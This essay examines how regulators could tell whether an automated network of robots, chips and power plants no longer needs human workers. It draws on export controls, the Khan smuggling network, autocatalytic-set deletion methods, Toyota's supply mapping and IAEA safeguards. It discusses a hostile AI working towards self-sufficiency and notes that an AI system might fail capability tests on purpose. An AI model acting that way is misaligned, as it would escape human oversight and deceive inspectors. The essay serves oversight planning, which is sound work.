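China is closer to having the whole chain under one government. Its policies aim to keep entire industrial value chains inside the country, according to MERICS. It already has the magnets, most of the humanoid makers and a growing reducer industry, but it still lacks Nvidia's computers and software and the best German and Japanese components. MERICS thinks Chinese firms may learn to replace those components, as they did with electric cars.

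A network inside one country would be easier to regulate, because one legislature could define it, one statistics office could collect the records, and one court could settle disputes. But that country's government could also exempt the entire network, for example by declaring robot production a military necessity. When the network crosses borders, any country that makes an irreplaceable input can keep the whole network dependent on people by requiring that people make that input.

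Suppose each government has an even chance of keeping such a requirement for ten years, independently of the others. If countries A, B and C each make a part that nobody else can, one requirement is enough to prevent a self-sufficient network, and the chance that at least one survives is 87.5 per cent. If one country makes all three parts, the chance is 50 per cent. If two rival countries each build a complete chain, both must keep their requirements, and the chance is 25 per cent. Real governments would influence each other, and rivals might well drop their rules together, but the order of the three cases would probably stay the same.

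Neither country's policy is about human labour. An unstaffed robot factory in Ohio would reduce American imports as much as one with five thousand workers. Self-reliance could therefore remove foreign control over a network without adding any human workers to it.

### Rules that follow a design, a service or a metal

Export controls usually apply when a product leaves the country where it was made. Three recent rules apply more broadly, and lawmakers might borrow from each when writing a law on robot networks.

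The US foreign direct product rule can bring a product under American export law even if a foreign company made it abroad and it contains no American parts. The rule applies if the product comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. The version for advanced chips, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, also depends on where the product is going. The bureau, which runs American export controls, has since rescinded most of that rule, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the chip provision remains worldwide in scope.

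A company that sells such a product without a licence risks fines and the loss of American supplies. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million foreign-made drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The threat works on firms that need American tools and customers, but the rule also gives firms a reason to learn to manage without them, and the threat has little effect on those that do.

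The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips depends on who will receive the computing power, wherever the data centre is. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. This was generally legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Now a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

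The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Officials can add up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. An operator therefore could not avoid the rule by putting 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Brazil and running them together. Few laws in force come as close to limiting a whole system across borders.

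The bureau relies on the chips' owners as well as their exporters to enforce the rule. An operator that starts serving such customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence. Operators already serving them have 90 days to get one, until about 17 February 2027, or they risk losing future supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

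A robot network could use remote computing in the same way. A's data centres could direct C's robots over the internet without A shipping any chips, so a rule that counted only the parts that crossed the border would miss much of what A supplied. The American approach would cover this if lawmakers based it on what the customer's machines do instead of where the customer has its headquarters.

In October 2025, China added five elements to the seven rare earths that already needed export licences. It also extended its controls for the first time to products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. A foreign magnet could need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value. The measures also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making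 technology.

China's power over foreign magnet factories comes from deciding on each shipment of raw material, since it could hardly inspect every factory but one that ignored the rules might get no more material. The foreign-made goods provision was due to start in December 2025, but in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. The older licences for seven elements, including the dysprosium and terbium used in strong magnets, remain in force.

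The pause shows that basing a safety rule on trade controls is risky, because governments use these controls to bargain and may give them up in exchange for a tariff cut. A requirement for human labour would offer little protection if it came up for renewal every two months in talks about something else. As written, none of the three rules would stop an unstaffed plant from buying anything, as long as its owner and purpose were acceptable.

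### The workshops that made centrifuge parts

The nuclear smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, shows how ordinary-looking parts in several countries can form a dangerous whole. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and took its centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Khan helped Pakistan build its own, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

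Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Each has about a hundred parts, and no single supplier made all of the roughly one million parts needed. A factory in Malaysia machined metal components, workshops in Turkey supplied motors and power units, and a firm in South Africa built the pipework to feed gas into the machines. Traders in Dubai handled the orders and used false paperwork to hide the destination. The Malaysian company said it had believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry. An inspector there would have seen precision aluminium and steel parts, which many lawful industries buy.

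Intelligence agencies and informants exposed the network. American and British agencies had followed it for years, reportedly with help from a Swiss engineer who worked inside the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over documents that revealed much of the rest of the network. The search at Taranto missed one container of parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

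Governments then tightened the rules on suppliers. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports, transit and brokering of materials that could help terrorists or other private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A month later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, agreed that its members should adopt "catch-all" controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted part if the exporter knows or learns that the buyer wants it for a nuclear weapons programme. Malaysia, which had no comprehensive law of this kind, passed one in 2010.

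Catch-all controls suit networks better than lists do, because they depend on what a part is for. But they work only if sellers can recognise a forbidden purpose. A bearing that will keep an unstaffed robot factory running does the same job as any other bearing, so its maker has no reason to be suspicious. Khan's network also needed people at every stage, and some of them talked. A network that had replaced its engineers, traders and ship's crews with machines would have fewer people to inform on it.

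### A treaty, matching laws or a few scarce parts

A treaty could cover A, B and C together, which no national test does. Its members could agree which tasks people must keep and assess the network as a whole. But some countries might not join, and some members might break the rules, as happened with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan never joined, so Khan worked from a country outside the treaty, and Iran and Libya bought from him even though they were members. Negotiations would also be slow, and Plan A's caps on robots show how hard it may be to find a formula that the largest producers accept.

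Matching national laws would require less agreement. If A, B and C all reserved the same repairs for people, the network could not legally do without human workers, and nobody would have to prove that the machines in the three countries formed one network. Resolution 1540 works somewhat like this, since each country writes its own law to meet a common duty. But owners would look for the weakest law. If C allowed robots to do repairs, owners in A and B could ship their worn machines there, and the human repair shops at home would lose work. SCSP similarly warns that shutting Chinese robot firms out of America will be ineffective unless other market economies do the same.

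Controlling a few scarce parts would involve the fewest governments. The countries that make the best chips, reducers, screws and magnets could sell them only to buyers who kept certain tasks for people. They could write this condition into export licences, which already restrict how buyers may use many goods. About half a dozen governments could then influence robot production almost everywhere. Each supplier country could also put pressure on the others, since China would need Japanese screws and Japan would need Chinese magnets.

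Self-reliance policies would weaken this arrangement, and so would using it to cut off another country's supply. When China restricted rare-earth shipments in 2010, Japan was buying about nine tenths of its supply from China. Japan then invested in an Australian mine, recycling and motors that need less of the metals, and by the end of the decade China's share of its supply was about 60 per cent. Buyers can also stockpile magnets and chips. Scarce parts might therefore give governments years, but probably not decades, to agree on something better.

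Countries outside the agreement matter most if together they can complete a supply chain. An outsider with ore and assembly plants but no chips would still need the members. If B and C both stayed out and learned to make chips, even poor ones, A's refusal to sell would no longer stop them. A ban would give them a reason to learn, and the extra growth that RAND thinks full automation could bring might give them another.

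The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with outsiders unusually well. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every member of the UN eventually ratified it. Affordable substitutes made joining much easier, however. Under a similar agreement on robots, a country that kept people in its factories might give up growth every year, so the payments would have to be far larger.

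Trade restrictions also have to come early, because they put pressure on an outsider only while it needs to trade with the members. A self-sufficient network wouldn't need to, so the restrictions would become ineffective when the members had most reason to use them.

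## How could anyone tell that a network had become self-sufficient?

A network could stop needing people without anybody noticing, because no owner would hand over a business at the point of adequacy, when machines can barely run it. People would stay in their jobs, and the accounts would look much the same. Cotra expects an "ambiguous period" in which AI systems do most of the research, large numbers of robots are at work, and people still do a few tasks. Nobody would be sure whether machines could replace those last people.

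The most direct test would be to send everyone home from every mine, fab and power station at once. No government would try it, since failure would leave the whole country without electricity. The result might also be hard to interpret. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines tens of thousands of AI agents writing terrible code that might still advance AI research a little over several years. In a trial lasting a few weeks, progress that slow would look the same as no progress. Nor would the trial show whether a network could replace its own machines if the first replacement took a year. Officials would therefore have to judge from records whether the network was self-sufficient.

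### Cotra's map of the AI supply chain

Cotra wants somebody to start compiling those records now. In Cotra and Lee, she describes a research project that would go through each stage of AI production, including TSMC's fabs and the power stations, and record what people do and what robots do. It would estimate how many robots, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems, and how many people could die today without affecting those systems. Researchers would repeat the survey to track how the numbers changed. Her own figure of tens of millions of people is only a guess, so even a rough first survey would be an improvement.

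To make such a map, researchers would have to ask whether machines could take over people's work at each stage if necessary. Payrolls would not be enough, because firms may employ people for work that machines could already do.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Fabs need chemicals, chemical plants need valves, and valve makers need steel. A researcher who stops tracing this chain too early will leave out people it depends on, but following every link would mean mapping the whole economy, including bakeries and furniture shops that AI systems could do without.

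### Why plant tests do not add up

Testing plants one at a time, by withdrawing each plant's staff and seeing whether it keeps running, could make a network seem either more or less self-sufficient than it is.

A network can still depend on human repair crews even if each of its plants can run without its own crew. Suppose ten plants each need 100 hours of skilled repair work a week, and each has its own human crew. An inspector sends one crew home for a month, and the plant keeps running because the other nine crews each work about 11 extra hours a week to cover for it. The inspector repeats the test at every plant, and all ten pass. But if all ten crews left together, 1,000 hours of repairs a week would go undone and every plant would eventually stop. Barring outside crews from the plant during the test would not fully solve the problem, because they could still repair its worn parts at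 their own plants and send them back.

Now suppose ten other plants have no human crews, and each keeps robots for a different kind of repair, such as mending motors or pipes. Every plant needs all ten kinds from time to time, so the robots travel between plants. An inspector who isolates any one of these plants will see it fail, because it can do only one of the ten kinds of repair it needs. Yet the ten plants together can run without people.

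Buffer stocks can hide both results. With six months of spares at every plant, the first network would run for a month without any of its crews, and an isolated plant in the second would also run for a month. The inspector could not tell which network depends on people.

Toyota once had an accidental test of this kind. In 1997 a fire halted production at a plant where its supplier Aisin Seiki made 80 to 90 per cent of several of Toyota's brake parts. Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, recounts that 22 of Toyota's 30 assembly lines stopped for three days. Other suppliers began making the parts, and Toyota was operating almost normally within six days. It kept Aisin as its only supplier because a second one would have cost too much, and an official remarked that the company had relearned that its system worked. When an earthquake knocked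 out a piston-ring factory in 2007, Toyota's plants again stopped for only three days.

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 damaged hundreds of parts makers at once, and Toyota took three months to return to its earlier level of production. Recovery was slower this time partly because the scarcest item was a microchip, which other firms could not start making as easily as a brake part. But earlier losses of single plants had mainly shown how well the other plants could help, so they were a poor guide to what would happen when many plants needed help at once.

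### Deleting whatever the rest cannot support

Chemists who study the origin of life have a better method. They want to know whether a mixture of molecules contains an autocatalytic set, a group of reactions that keeps itself going. Each reaction uses up some molecules and needs a catalyst, a molecule that speeds up the reaction without being consumed. The reactions in an autocatalytic set make all their own catalysts and ingredients, starting from a food set, a few simple molecules that the environment supplies.

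In 2004, Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel published an efficient way to find such sets. *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) sets out the steps. The method starts with every reaction and works out everything that those reactions could make from the food set. It then deletes each reaction that lacks an ingredient or has no catalyst among those products. It repeats this with the remaining reactions until there is nothing more to delete. The reactions left form the largest self-sustaining set in the mixture, which contains all the smaller ones. If no reactions are left, there is no such set.

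The repetition matters because each deletion can remove something that another reaction needs. In Hordijk's example of six reactions, one is deleted because it has no catalyst. It was the only source of another reaction's catalyst, so that reaction is deleted too, leaving four.

The same method can apply to a network of plants, with raw materials and energy from nature replacing the food set and maintenance replacing catalysts. One rule has to be stricter, because a reaction needs only one of its possible catalysts, but a plant usually needs every kind of maintenance on its list. Here is a hypothetical network of five processes, with the energy supply left out for simplicity.

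| Process | Makes | From | Maintenance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Ore | Rock | Repairs |
| Smelter | Metal | Ore | Repairs |
| Parts factory | Parts | Metal | Repairs |
| Repair depot | Repairs | Parts | Repairs |
| Sensor workshop | Sensors | Metal | Repairs, and calibration by people |

Robots do all the work except the calibration in the sensor workshop, which needs people. No process supplies people, so the workshop is deleted in the first round. None of the other processes uses sensors, according to the table, and their ore, metal, parts and repairs are all still available, so nothing is deleted in the second round. Four processes remain, and an official would conclude that the network contains a group that can run without people.

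But suppose whoever compiled the table forgot that the depot's repair robots wear out sensors. With that entry added, the first round still deletes the workshop. The second deletes the depot, which now has no source of sensors. The third deletes the mine, the smelter and the parts factory, which can no longer be repaired. Nothing survives, so the network depends on people, and the official's first conclusion was a false alarm.

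The entry for calibration might also be wrong. People calibrate the sensors at present, but if the depot's robots could do it, the workshop would no longer need anybody and all five processes would survive. Changing two entries in a five-row table has taken the number of surviving processes from four to none and then to five.

| Version of the table | What survives |
|---|---|
| As first compiled | Four processes |
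| With the depot's need for sensors added | Nothing |
| With robots also able to calibrate | All five processes |

*Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) illustrates three ways in which a set of reactions can fail to sustain itself, and each has an industrial equivalent. A reaction may have no catalyst, as when nobody knows how to maintain a machine. Its catalyst may come from outside the set, as when only people can do a repair. Or the set may be unable to make an ingredient it needs, as when a factory's metal comes from a mine that has closed.

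It also matters whether an item counts as an ingredient or as maintenance. Plants may maintain one another in a circle, as the depot and the workshop do in the last version of the table, but ingredients have to trace back to nature. Otherwise, two plants that each made their products entirely from the other's scrap would survive every round, even though in practice they would run out of material.

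Machines that maintain one another can keep a network going but may be unable to start it. Hordijk points out that if two molecules catalyse each other's production, one of them must first form without a catalyst. This sometimes happens by chance, but repair depots don't appear that way, so people would have built the first one. A network could therefore be self-sufficient while running and still be unable to recover from a complete stop.

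Officials could also use the method to compare steps that the law might reserve for people. They could remove one step and run the deletions again. If nothing survived, every self-sustaining group would need that step. If a group survived, reserving the step would not be enough. Hordijk describes a similar procedure for finding the smaller self-sustaining sets inside a large one.

The method gives a yes or no for each process and ignores quantities, so the depot would pass even if it could do only half the repairs the network needs. *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (Steel and Hordijk, 2018) adds reaction speeds to the theory. For industry, Hawkins and Simon's input-output arithmetic could account for quantities in the processes left after the deletions.

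The hard part would be filling in the table, since the calculation itself should be manageable. In the worst case the work grows with the number of products multiplied by the cube of the number of processes, but in Hordijk and Steel's tests on a simple chemical model it grew more slowly than the square of the number of processes. At that rate, 20,000 sites would take something like a few hundred million steps, which a laptop can do quickly. The method also avoids Collier's problem of where to draw the boundary, since an official could include everything and the deletions would leave only the group.

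### How far a disruption travels

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used one of the most detailed maps of a national supply network to follow the effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake from firm to firm. The disaster was a severe shock to a small part of the economy, as the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output.

Carvalho and colleagues used data from Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit agency that asks firms to name their suppliers and customers. The sample had 750,237 firms, of which 20,861 had their headquarters in the disaster area. They sorted the firms elsewhere in Japan by their distance from the disaster along the supply chain. A direct customer of a damaged firm was one link away, that customer's customers were two links away, and so on. They then compared each group's sales growth with that of similar firms at least five links away. They left out all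 firms in the four prefectures because damaged roads and railways might have affected them.

| Firms outside the disaster area | Shortfall in sales growth over the following year |
|---|---|
| Direct customers | 3.8 percentage points |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 points |
| Customers four links away | 2.1 points |
| Direct suppliers | 3.1 points |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 points |
| Suppliers four links away | 1.0 point |

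The groups had grown at similar rates in the year before the earthquake. The pattern also held in western Japan, which has a separate electricity system and had no power shortages. When the researchers randomly reassigned each firm's customers but kept the number the same, the effect almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the disruption followed real supply links.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster cut Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. In their model, the loss would have been 0.21 points if firms inside and outside the area had not traded with each other. More than half the loss therefore came from those trade links.

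An official who checked only a plant's direct suppliers would miss this kind of dependence, which was still measurable four links away. But sales growth was only a few points lower, which means that most firms found other suppliers, used up stocks or sold something else. Self-sufficiency depends on the inputs that have no substitute, and the study's average over thousands of firms does not show which those are.

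The Japanese data would also leave large gaps in a deletion table. The forms have room for only 24 suppliers and 24 customers, although the hundred best-connected firms have more than 4,000 suppliers each. Carvalho and colleagues filled in much of what was missing from other firms' reports, but they could not recover how much one firm buys from another, because the forms don't record amounts. The addresses are those of headquarters, not plants. The researchers had to drop foreign partners, so a Japanese factory that depended entirely on imported chips might appear to have no suppliers. The records also don't show who repairs a firm's machines or whether a robot could.

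### What Toyota did not know about its suppliers

A company has strong reasons to know its own supply chain, and few have studied theirs as carefully as Toyota. Yet Matsuo explains that Toyota dealt directly only with its first tier of suppliers, which dealt with the second tier, and so on. After the earthquake, car production depended on microchips that the manufacturer Renesas made at a single factory north of Tokyo. The chips reached Toyota inside components from firms such as Denso.

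The car industry's supply chain turned out to be shaped more like a barrel than the pyramid the industry had imagined, according to Kim's 2012 Reuters report, *Toyota*. One obscure firm at the bottom might supply several of the firms above it, whereas the industry had expected more and more firms at each lower level. Shinichi Sasaki, Toyota's head of purchasing, said the company's belief that it had a total grip on its supply chain had "proved to be an illusion".

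Toyota's representatives have differed slightly on how much the company knew about its suppliers. Masami Doi told AFP, in *Japan manufacturers in post tsunami rethink*, that it had known its first-tier suppliers but not those in the second, third or fourth tiers. Ten years later, a spokesperson said it had lacked information beyond the second tier, according to Williams in *A stronger supply chain since Fukushima*. On either account, Toyota knew its suppliers only one or two links from its own factories, while the effects that Carvalho and colleagues measured reached at least four links.

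Toyota then tried to map the rest. A year after the disaster, it had done so for about half of its 500 or more direct suppliers in Japan and found 1,500 sites, of which about 300 were at risk and were the only source of almost 1,000 parts. The other half declined to name their own suppliers, for competitive reasons, even though they depended on Toyota for business and had just been through a national disaster. They promised contingency plans instead. A regulator could compel such firms to answer, but it would have to protect the information and check whether the answers were complete.

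By about 2015, Toyota was tracking 13,000 suppliers and some 30,000 facilities, in places down to the tenth tier of its supply chain, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota tracking 13,000 suppliers in Japan*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. Toyota told Williams that it now needs half a day to find out how a disaster has affected its suppliers, down from about two weeks in 2011.

So a determined organisation can map a large network, at least in one country and for one product. Toyota's suppliers report the name and address of the site that makes each item, because Toyota wants to know what an earthquake might interrupt. But to show whether a network was self-sufficient, suppliers would also have to report what each site needs to keep running, including any tasks that only people can do. A network that makes chips, robots and electricity would involve many more products than a car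 does, and much of it would be abroad.

### How nuclear inspectors learned to look at whole countries

Nuclear inspectors have had to make the same shift, from checking single sites to checking whole systems. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. For its first decades, the IAEA mainly checked the sites each country had declared, measuring the uranium and plutonium at each one to make sure none was missing.

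Iraq showed the weakness of this approach. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that it had secretly run a large programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a complex they had been visiting. The declared material had been mostly in order, but nobody had been checking whether the declarations were complete.

The IAEA's governing board reaffirmed in 1992 that the agency could check whether a country had declared all its nuclear material. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history into a facility-level concept, an "integrated" concept developed around 2000, and a state-level concept introduced in 2004. Under the state-level concept, the agency plans inspections based on a country's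 nuclear activities and abilities as a whole.

The older method also had a flaw that any regulator of robots would be tempted to repeat. The agency listed inspection tasks for each type of facility but not what the tasks were supposed to achieve. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) acknowledges that inspectors therefore concentrated on completing the list. Someone inspecting robots with a checklist for each plant could likewise complete every item without learning anything about the network.

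The agency now starts with acquisition path analysis, which works backwards from a bomb. Analysts list every technically plausible route by which a country could get material for a weapon, break each route into steps, and then plan how to detect each step. The IAEA gives the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One possible path has four steps:

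1. The country diverts uranium from the conversion plant.
2. It makes the uranium into targets at a secret site.
3. It irradiates the targets in the declared reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium.
4. It separates the plutonium at another secret site.

Neither declared site could produce a weapon alone, and half of the path lies outside the sites that inspectors normally visit. But inspectors would need to catch only one step to expose the plan. If they had a 40 per cent chance of detecting each of the four steps, independently of the others, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

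A similar analysis could work backwards from a self-sufficient network. In the five-process example, if the depot's need for sensors is included, the path to self-sufficiency has one step: robots learn to calibrate sensors. Inspectors would therefore know to watch the workshop where that is done. A real network would have many paths, each with many steps, and some might run through research laboratories instead of plants. Cotra similarly recommends asking how a hostile AI would eventually become self-sufficient and watching for signs that it is taking steps towards it.

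Plutonium, however, is the same material wherever it turns up, and secretly separating it is a clear breach. The steps towards a self-sufficient network would mostly be ordinary, profitable investments that firms announce in press releases, so inspectors would find them easily but struggle to tell which ones mattered.

### Why some countries object

In 2012 the IAEA's member states asked for a report on the state-level concept, and many had further questions after receiving it in 2013. Russia was among the most vocal critics. Some governments feared that the agency would treat countries differently according to how much it trusted them, rely on intelligence from their rivals, or claim powers they had never agreed to give it.

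In its 2014 reply, the IAEA promised that the concept would create no new rights or duties. The agency would use the same procedures for all countries with the same type of agreement and would tailor its plans using a fixed list of six factors, such as a country's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. It would check information from third parties carefully, and most of its information would still come from the countries themselves and from inspections. It added that path analysis involves no judgement about whether a country intends to build a bomb.

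This is only partly reassuring, because analysts still have to decide which paths are plausible and how long each would take, and those estimates are uncertain and open to bias. But giving every country the same inspections would waste effort on those with hardly any nuclear industry. The change has also been slow. The agency had tailored plans for 53 countries in 2014, and *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, still described the transition to the state level as incomplete.

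The system is also weakest in the United States and China, where a robot regulator would have the most to do because the largest robot networks are likely to be there. Both are among the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and these five accept inspections only at facilities selected under voluntary agreements. The IAEA therefore has no mandate to look for undeclared material across either country. A robot regulator with the same limits would again be testing plants one at a time.

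### False alarms, missed cases and the burden of proof

A false alarm could lead a government to ban automation that threatened nobody, or to shut down plants that people rely on. Repeated false alarms would make officials less willing to act on a real one. A missed case could be worse, because people would lose their ability to stop the network by refusing to work, and might not find out until they needed it. They might regain that ability by removing robots from an essential step, but only if the owners and the machines still obeyed the law.

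How sure a regulator should be before acting depends on how harmful it would be to miss a self-sufficient network compared with raising a false alarm. If a miss would do 20 times as much harm, acting is worthwhile once the chance that the network is self-sufficient exceeds one in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. People who disagree about the danger of AI could therefore look at the same evidence and reasonably want different decisions.

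Somebody also has to interpret the evidence. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with the help of AI systems, notes that even with Plan A's heavy monitoring, a person must decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. It adds that in Plan A's imagined failures, the monitoring works but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee. The essay is weak evidence about real regulators, but the risk of deference would be at least as great with robots, since the companies would be reporting on their own plants.

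If the regulator bore the whole burden of proof, it would find it nearly impossible to act during Cotra's ambiguous period, because it would have to prove that no essential task in a huge network needed people while the firms held most of the information. But putting the whole burden on owners would be unfair and often futile. A smelter's owner cannot prove anything about a network whose members it has never heard of, and even Toyota could not have done so in 2011.

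It would make more sense to divide the burden according to who can know what. Each owner would report what its own plant uses, who maintains it and which tasks its machines cannot do. The regulator would combine the reports and run the deletions. Owners who wanted to avoid restrictions would have a reason to exaggerate their need for people. An owner who said that only people could calibrate a sensor should therefore have to support the claim, for example by letting inspectors watch robots try. This test would be imperfect, because an owner could use its least capable robot or an AI system could fail on purpose.

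Officials could deal with the remaining doubts by running the deletions twice, first assuming that every doubtful task needs people and then that machines could do them all. If a group survives the first run, the network is probably self-sufficient. If nothing survives the second, it probably still depends on people. If the results differ, the answer depends on the doubtful tasks, and the regulator can send inspectors to check those first. Neither run would reveal a need that everyone forgot to list, like the depot's sensors, and the same omission could distort the result every year.

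Nuclear safeguards could be a model for handling remaining doubts. The IAEA offers credible assurance rather than certainty. It does not automatically treat unanswered questions as proof of guilt, but it reaches a favourable conclusion about a country only after it has finished the necessary checks and dealt with every anomaly it found. A robot regulator could likewise refuse permission to automate another essential step until the owners had answered its questions. The burden of missing information would then fall first on the firms best able to supply it, and the people already working at that step would keep their jobs in the meantime.
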